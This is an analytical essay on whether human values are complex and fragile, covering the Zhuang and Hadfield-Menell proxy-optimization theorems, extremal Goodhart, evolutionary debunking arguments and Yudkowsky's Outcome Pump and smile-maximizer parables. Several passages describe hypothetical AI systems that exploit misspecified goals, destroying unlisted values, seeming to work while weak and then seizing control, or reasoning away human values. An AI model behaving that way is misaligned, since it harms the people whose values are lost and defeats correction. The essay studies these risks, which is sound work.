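One reader thought a capable successor would recreate any lost values that were useful. Deep Blue evaluated chess positions with a function of about 8,000 parts. Someone who deleted them all could build a replacement that played just as well, knowing only that the aim was to win. On this view, human values are the same kind of detail as those parts. Another reader replied that if Deep Blue had enjoyed the 8,000 parts for their own sake and not cared about winning, the replacement would not have preserved what it valued. Similarly, a process that recovered fitness but discarded human desires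 would lose what people care about.

In the discussion under the essay, one participant guessed how likely other minds were to share three human traits:

| Trait | Evolved aliens | A paperclip-maximizing machine |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| Boredom that demands a steady supply of novelty | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humour | Low | Low |

The machine in the last column either emerged from self-improving code or came from programmers who did not know what they were doing. The participant expected aliens to have pleasure and pain because reward learning can evolve more easily than planning. Another reader fairly complained that the other guesses had hardly any argument behind them. Still, those guesses suggest that boredom is not purely an accident of human ancestry. If evolved minds have a medium chance of getting it, then evolution tends to produce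 it, and machines are less likely to have it because they arise differently.

### The dispute about boredom

Many critics of the essay think machines would get bored too. An agent that always does the same thing can easily get stuck with a poor method. A machine whose goal is to get as much gold as possible has to look for new deposits, do science and invent better drills. The critics conclude that any capable agent will explore, even if nobody gives it a love of novelty.

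Yudkowsky agrees that a machine would explore, but replies that it would explore less and less if exploring were a means to something else. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips would use some of its resources to search for better methods and the rest to make paperclips by the best method it had found. As further improvements became rarer, it would search less and make more paperclips by the same method.

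Suppose, for example, that a machine has 1,000 workshops, each making 100 paperclips a day. Using one workshop for research for a day means making 100 fewer paperclips. At first, a day of research has a one in 20 chance of raising every workshop's output by 1 percent, which would add 1,000 paperclips a day in total. The expected gain is 50 paperclips a day, which makes up for the lost production in two days. Later, when the easy improvements are gone, the chance is one in a million. The expected gain is then 0.001 paperclips a day, and making up for the lost production takes 100,000 days, or about 274 years.

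A machine that expects to last for billions of years would still do that research, so exploration could continue for a very long time. But 999 out of 1,000 workshops would repeat the same work the whole time, and the research would stop once there was nothing better to find.

This fits the worm-hunting experiments by Sorg and colleagues, in which a reward for novelty stopped helping once agents could plan far enough ahead. But the same experiments also partly support the critics. Every real machine will have limits of some kind, so its designers might find that it works better if it likes novelty for its own sake.

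One reader cited Lévy flights, a search pattern that mixes many short moves with a few very long ones. The reader said that fruit flies and coastguards both use it because it is mathematically optimal. It is a good way to look for scattered things in unknown places, but a machine that already has a map of those places does not need it.

A reader made the more serious criticism that Yudkowsky's reply assumes a machine without rivals. If many intelligent agents compete, each one keeps changing the conditions the others face, so methods that were once the best stop working. The reader argued that parrots, dogs and humans, which live fairly long and have to learn a lot, suffer from boredom, while spiders and sea urchins, whose behaviour is mostly innate, apparently do not. On this view, minds that had to keep competing would have to keep learning, and would therefore still feel boredom for as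 long as the competition lasted.

This is probably right about learning, but the competition would preserve only the kinds of curiosity that help an agent win. Machines in a permanent arms race might keep inventing weapons without ever writing a song. The competition could also end if one machine won or if they all agreed to stop.

Some readers doubted that even a paperclip maximizer would be dull, since it would have to master fusion, take planets apart and solve harder problems than humans ever have. Its history could make wonderful books, but there would be no one to write or read them, and a history could interest a human observer even if no one enjoyed living through it. These readers may be right that capable machines would explore, but that doesn't show that the exploring would replace what people get from novelty.

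It is also unclear how much novelty people want. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* noted that some people happily play *Mario Kart* thousands of times, while others must have the newest *Final Fantasy*. Many people love bowling, which is repetitive. If Yudkowsky has described the tastes of only one kind of person, the first of the three cases would be a disaster for those people and a smaller loss for everyone else.

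### Sums and products

Whether losing one value ruins the rest depends on how the values combine. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0 to 1, and one falls to 0 while the others stay at 1. If the worth of the future is the sum of the scores, it is still 90 percent of the maximum. If it is their product, it falls to 0.

Small shortfalls in every value also have different effects. The table below includes a case with 245 values because *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* mentions a 245th component of the human utility function.

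| What goes wrong | Worth left if values add | Worth left if values multiply |
|---|---|---|
| One of 10 values is missing | 90% | 0% |
| All 10 values reach 90% | 90% | 35% |
| One of 245 values is missing | 99.6% | 0% |
| All 245 values reach 99% | 99% | 9% |

Having more values makes each omission less serious if values add, but if they multiply, it makes small errors much more serious and gives a designer more chances to leave out something essential. Fragility therefore doesn't follow from complexity. Someone who accepts the fourth step of the argument, that no short description captures what people value, still needs a reason to think that values multiply, or that losing one would ruin the rest in some other way.

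Values multiply when one is a condition for the others to count. Consciousness is the most convincing example, since it is hard to see what good music or friendship would do in a world where nobody experienced anything. Contact with reality is a condition for some things and not others. An imaginary friend is a poor replacement for a real one, but imaginary music may be nearly as good as the real thing. A small formula can represent both kinds of dependence:

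*V* = *e* × (*m* + *f* × *r*),

where *e* records whether anyone has experiences, *m* is the enjoyment of music, *f* is the feeling of friendship and *r* records whether the friends exist. Setting *r* to zero removes friendship and leaves music. Setting *e* to zero removes everything. A mixture like this fits Yudkowsky's statement that some single losses would destroy all value and others would not.

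Boredom works somewhat differently, because the first showing of a wonderful experience is worth something whether or not repeats follow. The value of the whole series depends on how much the repeats add. If each is worth half as much as the one before, an endless series is worth only twice the first showing (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), and a universe filled with it is almost entirely wasted. If each is worth as much as the first, a billion repeats are worth a billion times as much, and nothing is wasted. Most people would probably say the repeats lose their worth, but that is a judgement about value, which the evolutionary history of boredom can't confirm.

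### When a goal leaves something out

Adding values together doesn't guarantee safety either. In the table, a missing value stayed at zero, but a powerful machine might use up whatever supports that value, which is worse than neglecting it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this would happen.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, and human utility *U* rises whenever any of them rises. To represent limited resources, a constraint function *C* also rises with every attribute, and only states where *C* is at most zero are possible. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine gets a proxy for human utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and raises the proxy as far as it can.

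Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources that the machine could use to raise an attribute in its goal. The state would not be final, because the machine could still score higher on its goal.

Leaving out some values is not necessarily a disaster. In the paper's example, the owners of a website care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, which is 29 percent less.

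The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility *u*, the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as *u* must be compact. Here that means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. If and only if this condition holds, every proxy that omits an attribute can push utility below any level, whatever route the machine takes, provided the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

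The condition can hold even when utility is a plain sum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ),

which measures how much utility a little more of attribute *s*ᵢ brings for the resources it takes. It is enough that *U* and *C* are both sums over the attributes, that each sensitivity never rises and eventually approaches zero as its attribute grows, and that every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

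Here is an invented example with two attributes, *x* and *y*, that can add up to at most 2. Utility is (1 − e⁻ˣ) + (1 − e⁻ʸ). Neither attribute can contribute more than 1, however high it goes, but each does more and more harm as it falls below zero. The best choice is 1 of each, which gives a utility of 1.26. A machine that cares only about *x* lowers *y* to its minimum:

| Minimum of *y* | Final *x* | Utility |
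|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| −2 | 4 | −5.4 |
| −5 | 7 | −146.4 |

In every row, the goal leaves out the same attribute. The outcome depends on how far that attribute can fall, which depends on whether the value has an opposite. The amount of music in a world can only fall to zero, but wellbeing can fall below zero because a world can contain a great deal of pain.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), but one of its reviewers thought careless readers would take the paper to prove more than it does. As this reviewer restated it, the second theorem is nearly a truism: moving arbitrarily far must eventually do unlimited harm, unless it is possible to move arbitrarily far without doing such harm. The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that every attribute competes with every other for the same resources. But a machine running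 a factory that needs healthy workers would have a reason to protect their health even if its goal didn't include it. Another reviewer doubted that a fixed list of numbers can represent human preferences, and also objected that no AI system could carry out arbitrary tasks, though that objection is weaker now than it was in 2020.

The result also depends on nobody changing the machine's goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they repeatedly give the machine a new proxy made of the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. This requires a machine that wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. But as a reviewer noted, working out the sensitivities requires knowing the true utility function, and anyone who knew that could give it to the machine directly. The paper's other remedy, holding every omitted attribute constant,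 has odd results in a changing world. For example, if the goal omits a tree's height, the machine has to keep cutting the tree back as it grows.

Another option is to limit how hard the machine optimizes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss this option. In the example above, a machine that stopped after lowering *y* from 1 to 0.5 would have reduced utility only from 1.26 to 1.17.

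### Small errors and whole omissions

The theorem is about goals that leave something out entirely, not goals that get the proportions wrong. In the two-attribute example, suppose the machine's goal includes both attributes but gives one three times the weight of the other. The machine then reaches a utility of 1.15, a loss of 9 percent, regardless of how low either attribute could have fallen. An attribute with even a modest weight in the goal becomes more worth protecting as it gets scarcer.

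Yudkowsky has sometimes claimed that small errors are ruinous too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if someone begins to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result "falls off rapidly". Carlsmith also notes the AI researcher Katja Grace's objection that the three cases in *Value is Fragile*, each of which lacks a whole value, are rather special ways of being slightly wrong.

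Faces illustrate the objection. Someone who tries to define a face in words may forget to mention nostrils, and every face drawn from that definition will look horrible. A system that has learned from many pictures of faces may draw them slightly wrong, but it will include the nostrils. A machine that learned human values from examples might make similarly small mistakes, and the future it produced might be very good, though not the best possible.

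However, producing a typical face is easier than producing the most facelike image possible. A system trying to produce the most facelike image will search through strange images unlike its examples, and may settle on one that scores highly but looks like nothing at all. Carlsmith describes a general form of this argument, called *extremal Goodhart* after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. A slightly wrong utility function may agree well with the true one in familiar situations but not across the far larger space that extreme optimization searches. If the two functions don't agree at all there, the outcome that the wrong one ranks highest is no better, according to the true one, than a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless.

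Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down. It didn't break down in the two-attribute example, where the wrong weights led to a nearly ideal outcome even under perfect optimization, because both functions had diminishing returns and included the same two attributes.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a number β to measure how badly a specification misrepresents human values, with zero meaning a perfect specification. In its simpler model, any nontrivial amount of error allows at least some catastrophic value functions, but this doesn't imply that a typical function within the allowed error is catastrophic. A second, more encouraging theorem shows that the more states of the world humans regard as perfect, the more error is acceptable, much as a person who would be fully content with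 any of a million futures is easier to serve than one who would accept only one.

An incomplete goal does the most harm if a machine takes control suddenly and keeps that goal permanently. If machines gain influence gradually, people can notice what is going wrong and correct it, as they already do, imperfectly, with companies and governments whose aims differ from their own. The outcome then depends on whether the corrections come faster than the influence grows, which cannot be determined by analyzing human values.

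### Other people's values

If small differences in values lead to worthless futures, the differences between people's values should too. Carlsmith's January 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism* explores this idea. Yudkowsky thinks a mind that is content to repeat one perfect experience, or to live among illusions, would destroy nearly all value. Some of Carlsmith's friends have such values. If they still had them after careful reflection, their ideal future would be about as worthless by Yudkowsky's standard as a universe of paperclips.

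Even people with similar moral views can want very different things if given unlimited power. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday decisions, but a classical utilitarian with unlimited power would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian would be satisfied with an empty universe, or with one full of paperclips, provided nobody in it could suffer. Classical utilitarians might also disagree among themselves about exactly what the best pleasure is, and each would then regard the others' universes as mostly wasted.

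A person who took the argument far enough would trust neither other people nor their own later self with the future, since a good book or a love affair might change that later self's values. Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky does not hold this view, and treats the conclusion as a sign that something in the argument needs changing.

One possible change is to suppose that people's values would converge if they thought for long enough. That may be true, but Carlsmith calls it a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Evidence that adults learn many of their values from their particular cultures and experiences makes convergence harder to assume. Another possible change is to suppose that selfish and local wants are easily satisfied, so that people would use most of a vast future to satisfy more generous ones. Carlsmith asks why, in that case, a machine's wants couldn't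 be easily satisfied too.

Carlsmith himself expects that a great many people would create something far better than paperclips if they had such power. If so, small differences in values don't always ruin the result, and comparing people may help show which differences matter. Two people who value friendship to different degrees are like the designers and their machine with the wrong weights, while someone who sees no value in consciousness is like the machine with a missing attribute.

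Much of the danger also depends on the assumption that one agent, human or artificial, gets to arrange the whole universe to its taste. People have always had different values, and they can live together partly because laws, rivals and shared norms prevent anyone from imposing their own perfect world. But dividing power is not enough by itself. Carlsmith points out that a future divided between machines that maximize staples and machines that maximize thumbtacks might be hardly better than one full of paperclips. Someone who cares about what people value would need enough power to protect it, though not all the power.

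## Whether an evolved origin is a reason to keep a value or to discard it

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a good future would serve the drives people actually have. Some philosophers accept the same biology but reject this assumption. They argue that if people have an intuition only because it helped their ancestors reproduce, that is a reason to distrust it, and that ethics should rest on a few principles that don't have this kind of origin.

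An *evolutionary debunking argument* is an argument that we lose our justification for a value when we learn that it evolved. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain it with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you find out that someone gave you a pill that causes this belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it. People who make this argument claim that natural selection worked like the pill, because it spread whatever attitudes helped people reproduce, whether or not they were correct. Some versions target one kind of value, such as the desire for revenge, and others target all values.

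### Incest, trolleys and punishment

*Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer, 2005) begins with experiments on how people make moral judgements. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said this was wrong. They mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm, remembered that the story ruled both out, and still said it was wrong. The aversion that kept kibbutz children apart seems to work the same way, since knowing that its original purpose doesn't apply has little effect on it.

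Singer's main example is a pair of imaginary cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say you should throw the switch. In the second, you can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people say you shouldn't, although the numbers are the same. Philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies both answers, such as a rule against using a person as a means. But most people would also divert the trolley onto a loop where the stranger's body stops it, which uses him as a means too.

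Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, looked for the cause of these answers instead of a justification. In brain scans, dilemmas about close-up harm produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, and the minority who approved of pushing took longer to answer. Singer called these results preliminary but thought evolution could explain them. For most of human history people could attack each other only at close range, so they evolved a strong reaction to pushing and strangling, and none to throwing switches. Singer doesn't think it matters morally that one way of killing is a million years old and the other is about two hundred years old.

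He doesn't derive an ethical theory from evolution, and he calls it a mistake to read moral progress into evolution. He concludes that intuitions like the one about the footbridge shouldn't count as evidence against a theory. Critics of utilitarianism had relied on such intuitions for decades. John Rawls had also built his method of reflective equilibrium on considered judgements, which philosophers adjust along with their principles until the two agree.

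Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) extends the criticism to *deontology*, the kind of ethics that emphasizes rights and duties. He thinks deontologists mostly invent reasons for judgments they have already made emotionally. His best example is punishment. Selection gave people a direct desire to punish cheats, rather than a desire for future cooperation and the knowledge that punishment often helps to secure it. Similarly, it gave them hunger rather than a theory of nutrition. People therefore want wrongdoers to suffer even when no good will come of it. Greene thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if this desire, which evolved because it promoted cooperation, also reflected a truth about what wrongdoers deserve.

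Greene's argument is very close to Yudkowsky's account of sugar. Greene attributes moral judgement to "a hodgepodge of emotional dispositions", and thinks it very unlikely that any coherent theory could accommodate all our moral intuitions. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that no simple principle fits what people feel, but Yudkowsky concludes that we should reject the principle, while Greene concludes that we should reject many of the feelings.

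### Whether the simple principle survives

Singer admits that utilitarianism also rests on an intuition, such as that five deaths are worse than one. He suggests that this intuition is rational, like the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's axiom that no individual's good matters more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. Singer's evidence is that selection doesn't favour concern for strangers merely because they are human. Competition between whole species is too slow and rare to have much effect, so general benevolence is unlikely to be an adaptation.

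But impartial concern could still be a by-product of adaptations. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), one speaker asks how evolution could have produced Gandhi, and the other sketches an answer. People evolved the ability to argue about what their group should do. They also have empathy, a sense of fairness and perhaps a preference for simplicity in moral rules, which may have carried over from reasoning about facts. Together these could lead someone to the general rule that you shouldn't hurt people. The sketch is speculative, but if it is roughly right, impartial concern has an evolutionary explanation too. Greene says, in discussing retribution, that inclinations that arose as by-products are unlikely to match an independent moral truth. The same reasoning seems to apply to impartiality.

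Singer could reply that some by-products of evolution deserve trust. People can prove theorems, though that ability didn't help their ancestors have more children, and perhaps reasoning led people to impartiality in the same way. This is a fair reply about counting, since reason can establish that five is more than one, but reason doesn't establish what to count. Greene suspects that even weighing costs and benefits requires some emotion, one that works more like a currency than an alarm. If pain is what we should count, selection shaped that value as clearly as any other, because animals that didn't mind injuries left fewer descendants.

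Some philosophers answer that pain is bad because of how it feels, whatever people believe about it, so the history of their beliefs doesn't matter. This may well save the view that pleasure is good and pain is bad. But it gives up the general rule that an evolved origin counts against a value, and without that rule, anyone who wants to discard the other values must argue against each one separately.

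The trolley cases also concern which *acts* are permissible, while most of the complexity Yudkowsky describes concerns what makes an *outcome* good. Someone could push the stranger off the footbridge and still value knowledge, beauty, freedom and friendship for their own sake, along with happiness. If Singer and Greene are right, people should give up retribution and some rules about killing, but showing that only happiness is valuable for its own sake would take a separate argument.

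### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses similar premises to argue against realism, the view that there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, so realists have to explain how that influence relates to those truths. If there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for human values to be anywhere near correct. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If there is a relation, it is presumably that ancestors who perceived the truths had more children. But biologists have a simpler explanation, which is that parents who felt that their children's lives mattered looked after them, whether or not the feeling was true.

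Street concludes that realists should give up realism, because antirealists can accept that our values have non-rational causes without concluding that those values are mistaken. If what is valuable depends on what people care about, and they care about many things, then many things are valuable. Her argument therefore threatens Singer more than Yudkowsky, if Singer regards Sidgwick's axiom as true independently of anyone's attitudes. It also challenges Toby Ord's suggestion that value might be simple because it doesn't depend on human psychology.

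Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, offers one realist reply. He argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular claim about value is true and the other side if it is false, and that either way the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts they already had. Antirealism also doesn't protect every value. Dale and Saad imagine someone who thinks that wasting food is always wrong. On an antirealist theory that makes moral facts depend on what people would accept after fully informed reflection, this attitude is mistaken if learning its evolutionary history would lead people to drop it.

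### Judging brains with brains

Yudkowsky once thought that the goodness of human happiness might be a self-serving delusion, and he tried to be ready to follow some external morality if he found one. *The Meaning of Right* (2008) explains why he changed his mind. Someone who knew nothing about morality would have no grounds for rejecting the rule "do whatever Emperor Ming says", or "do whatever maximizes inclusive genetic fitness". Anyone who rejects these rules is already using some knowledge of what is right.

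"If our brains are untrustworthy, it is only our own brains that say so," and the same applies to doubts about evolved values. Stars and mountains don't make judgements, so people who condemn part of human nature have to do it by a human standard. Yudkowsky describes that standard as an enormous computation that nobody can write down, which takes into account whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and so on. It also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind, but not whether something helps to spread genes. People have this standard because of evolution, but a mother who applies it has no reason to love her child less just because her love evolved.

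Yudkowsky also treats the standard as fixed. If a pill made him want to kill people, he holds, killing would still be wrong, because "right" refers to the standard he has now and not to whatever he might come to want. His view therefore differs from theories on which another course of evolution would have led to other moral truths. He thinks aliens who valued only paperclips would care about something other than morality, rather than have a different morality.

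In the discussion under *Value is Fragile*, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the universe was then "terribly lucky" to have produced human-like values and not some others. Yudkowsky referred him to *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, which calls the appearance of love a "moral miracle", surprising only from the point of view of the morality that appeared. Love could only have begun from something that was not love. People look back with the values evolution gave them and marvel that it produced exactly those values. The essay adds that it would be a real coincidence if the stars also declared that flowers are beautiful.

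This explains why people would feel lucky whatever they valued, but it answers only part of Hanson's question. Another reader distinguished between a species evolving particular values and then approving of them. The approval is close to certain, but evolving those values may still have been very unlikely. If most evolved species would build futures that humans would find worthless, then by human standards it really was lucky that human values evolved. How lucky depends on the biological question of how often evolution produces things like sympathy and curiosity.

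### Telling a value from a bias

Another participant in that discussion raised a harder case, which is that people are often most motivated when they have someone to fear and hate. This hostility to outsiders also evolved, and he thought most people there would rather lose it. A critic asked whether he would also give up his special care for family, friends and lovers, and warned that losing a large part of one's personality can be a real sacrifice. The participant replied that caring for friends doesn't require hating strangers. He wanted to lose the hatred because it kept conflicting with values he ranked higher, including rationality and a wider altruism.

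Yudkowsky's position allows this, because he denies any general rule that we should trust evolution or our intuitions. If a man says that interracial marriage disgusts him and calls this his moral intuition, Yudkowsky answers that the man has only *mentioned* an intuition. To *use* one is to offer an argument, for instance that a marriage between consenting adults hurts nobody. The disgust then has to compete with everything else the man cares about.

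Where a feeling comes from can matter in that competition. Greene describes an experiment in which Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word, such as "often". Some of them then read about a student representative who "often picks" discussion topics of broad interest, and many rated this harmless behaviour as somewhat wrong. One said he seemed to be up to something. Presumably they would withdraw the judgement if they learned about the hypnosis, because nothing else they believed supported it. But a parent who learns why parental love evolved usually goes on loving the child.

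So the reply does give a way to tell a value from a bias. People learn the facts, including what caused the feeling, and see whether their other values still support it. But different people may get different results. Someone with weaker altruism and stronger group loyalty might examine his hostility carefully and keep it, and a thoughtful utilitarian might examine everything and keep only happiness. Yudkowsky could argue that the utilitarian has missed something, but not that the method rules out that conclusion. He sees reason to hope that humans would agree more after long reflection than they do now, but admits they might not.

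### Machines that meet these arguments

Dale and Saad consider what happens when an AI system uses debunking arguments against values. Keeping such arguments from a capable system probably won't work, since it could find them or work them out for itself. Training it to accept a few good ones is also risky, because a system that learns to reject prejudice against animals as a product of tribal instincts might go on to reject friendship and family for the same reason. The critic raised the same problem about hostility to outsiders, but here the AI system would decide how far to take the argument.

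They recommend that AI systems err on the side of changing their values too little, while letting humans correct them. A safe system could become dangerous if it handles debunking arguments badly, though handling them well would not be enough to make a dangerous system safe. They also propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when a large majority or all of its members agree. In their example, three copies of the language model GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. A tester gives them invented evidence that evolution is the only reason people think early death is bad, then asks them to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget. If the vote must be unanimous, one vote against is enough to save the person.

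This is only a proposal, and copies of one model may share blind spots. Dale and Saad accept that it doesn't suit situations like driving, where doing nothing can be fatal. A high threshold also protects bad values that are already in force. In a society with slavery, a single member who defended slavery could have blocked abolition. The human overseers would have to replace that member, so the parliament mostly postpones the moral question.

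### If a simple ethics is right

If Singer's simple principle survives and happiness is the only thing worth promoting, the fourth step of the complexity argument would still be true of what people *want*, but not of what *matters*. The fifth step would lose most of its examples, because a future of brains fixed at maximum happiness would be close to ideal, and a mind without boredom that replayed one perfect experience forever would have lost nothing of value.

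The sixth step would be weaker but would still have some force. Most of the corrections in Yudkowsky's dialogue about "worthwhile happiness" would be unnecessary, since it wouldn't matter whether relationships were real. But programmers would still have to specify what happiness is and which physical systems feel it. If they got that wrong, the future might contain nothing of value, because no other value would make up for the loss of happiness.

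A designer who isn't sure which view is right has to consider how good each outcome would be under both views, as well as which view is more probable. In an invented example, a universe of identical blissful brains scores 100 if only happiness matters and 0 if many things do. A universe of varied, happy lives scores 40 if only happiness matters and 100 if many things do. A designer who is 60 percent confident that only happiness matters should choose the varied lives, which have an expected score of 64 against 60 for the blissful brains. Above 62.5 percent confidence, the blissful brains have the higher expected score. The calculation assumes that 100 points on one view are worth as much as 100 on the other, and Dale and Saad point out that it is unclear how to make such comparisons.

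## From complicated values to the difficulty of writing them into a machine

A designer who has decided which values to keep still has to get them into a machine. This could be hard because programmers can't write the values down, because the machine can't identify which outcomes fit them, or because it can identify those outcomes but acts on some other goal. Early writers on AI risk often did not distinguish between these difficulties, and since 2023 people have argued about which one those writers thought was hard.

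### The burning building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes the Outcome Pump, a device with no mind that contains a tiny time machine and can undo an outcome by resetting time. The user sets each outcome's chance of triggering a reset, and outcomes become more likely in proportion to their chance of avoiding one. If heads has a 99 percent chance of triggering a reset and tails a 1 percent chance, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times out of 100.

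In the story, your elderly mother is inside a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. The pump doesn't understand English, but it has scanners, so you hold up a photograph of her, have it identify her whole body, and make a reset less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has a button for users who regret their wish, and it strongly avoids outcomes in which anyone presses it. A burning beam falls on you as you reach for the button.

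You could add that the building must not explode, but then your mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each added condition records your judgement of one outcome, and there are far too many outcomes to list. Asking for her to be alive isn't enough either, because you also want her unburned and not terrified. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but you would rather the dog lived. You might hesitate if saving her meant losing every copy of a Bach fugue, or if she had only 18 months to live anyway. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

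The original wish looks safe because a person who hears it never considers blowing up the building. Yudkowsky finds the same mistake in the history of biology. Some early biologists thought only of solutions they would have chosen themselves, so they expected selection for small populations to produce animals that held back from breeding. When researchers imposed this selection in the laboratory, the animals evolved to eat each other, especially immature females.

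How badly the wish goes depends on how strongly the pump favours distance. Suppose that without the pump, a firefighter has a one in ten chance of carrying the mother 50 metres away, and an explosion has a one in a million chance of throwing her 200 metres. If the chance of escaping a reset is proportional to distance, the pump makes the explosion four times as likely relative to the rescue, but the rescue is still 25,000 times as likely as the explosion. If that chance instead rises tenfold with every 10 metres, the explosion gains a factor of 10¹⁵ and becomes ten billion times as likely as the rescue. So the story works only if the pump very strongly favours greater distances. Yudkowsky more or less grants this, since he puts genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent in a separate class.

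The difficulty in this essay is writing the values down. The pump does exactly what its settings specify and can't understand or misunderstand anything. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky insisted that the essay was about the algorithmic complexity of human values and had never been about what a superintelligence could predict or understand.

### Smiles and tanks

A programmer might avoid writing human values down by letting a machine learn them from examples. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer that was better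 than any human and would not make such a silly mistake.

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) responds with a story he had heard in several versions and never traced to a source. The US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers train it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it sorts another 100 photographs perfectly. But the Pentagon finds that it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Muehlhauser and Helm repeat a version in which the researchers discover the failure themselves, another reason to treat the story as a parable.

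A small example shows the mathematics behind the parable. A picture of three black or white pixels can take 8 forms, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort the possible pictures into smiles and non-smiles. If someone labels five of the eight pictures, 2³ = 8 sortings still agree with every label. With 256 by 256 pixels there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, so any realistic set of labels leaves an enormous number of sortings open. The one a machine learns depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to generalize in some ways and not others.

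Although examples alone never determine the answer, it doesn't follow that machines will choose a bad one. The argument about random 1,000-byte strings had a similar gap. Learning methods don't choose among the sortings at random, and some generalize much as people do. Hibbard wrote in *Reply to AIRisk* that even simple networks can learn to tell tiny smiley faces from human faces, and he was right on that narrow point.

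Yudkowsky gives the example of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American on life support. An AI that had seen only living and dead people from ancient Greece could not work out whether switching off her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the people labelling those examples never had to use the moral considerations that her case raises. A machine could therefore match every label in its training examples and still lack the information it needs to judge a new case.

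This essay is mainly about recognition, but it ends by arguing that recognition would not be enough. Suppose the machine learns exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire human faces into permanent smiles and make copies. The machine fails even though it recognizes smiles perfectly, because its designer gave it the wrong goal.

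### Why the goal looks simple to the person who has it

Muehlhauser and Helm ask readers to imagine an enormously powerful genie that takes everything literally and will return in fifty years to enforce, throughout the universe, whatever consistent moral principles they give it. If its goal is human pleasure, it could make lying motionless on the ground as pleasurable as possible, since according to neuroscientists pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. If its goal is to satisfy people's desires, it could rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground, and then nobody's desires would conflict. The genie would try to get around a separate list of forbidden acts. A rule inside the goal, such as one against harming humans, would need definitions of "harm" and "human".

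They also report an experiment in which researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then handed each man the photograph he had supposedly chosen and asked for his reasons. Sometimes they had secretly swapped the photographs, and very few men noticed. Some praised the woman's smile, although they had picked a solemn face. This is good evidence that people can't reliably report what they want, which is a problem for anyone planning to write it down. But people could be just as ignorant of a simple preference, so the experiment isn't evidence that what they want is complicated.

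In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom points out that no programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it. Defining it as enjoyment of the potential in human nature replaces one undefined phrase with another. The definition has to continue until it reaches mathematical operations and the addresses of memory registers. Bostrom argues that human goals, like vision, are more complex than they seem. Vision seems simple because people see without effort, but it requires a great deal of the brain's machinery.

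Evolution helps explain why short instructions work between people. Muehlhauser and Helm describe common sense as a set of complex adaptations that an artificial mind would not necessarily have. *Value is complex and fragile* (2012), a popular introduction from the same year, points out that no cake recipe tells the cook to leave out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas, but a mind that "didn't evolve with us" wouldn't know to leave them out.

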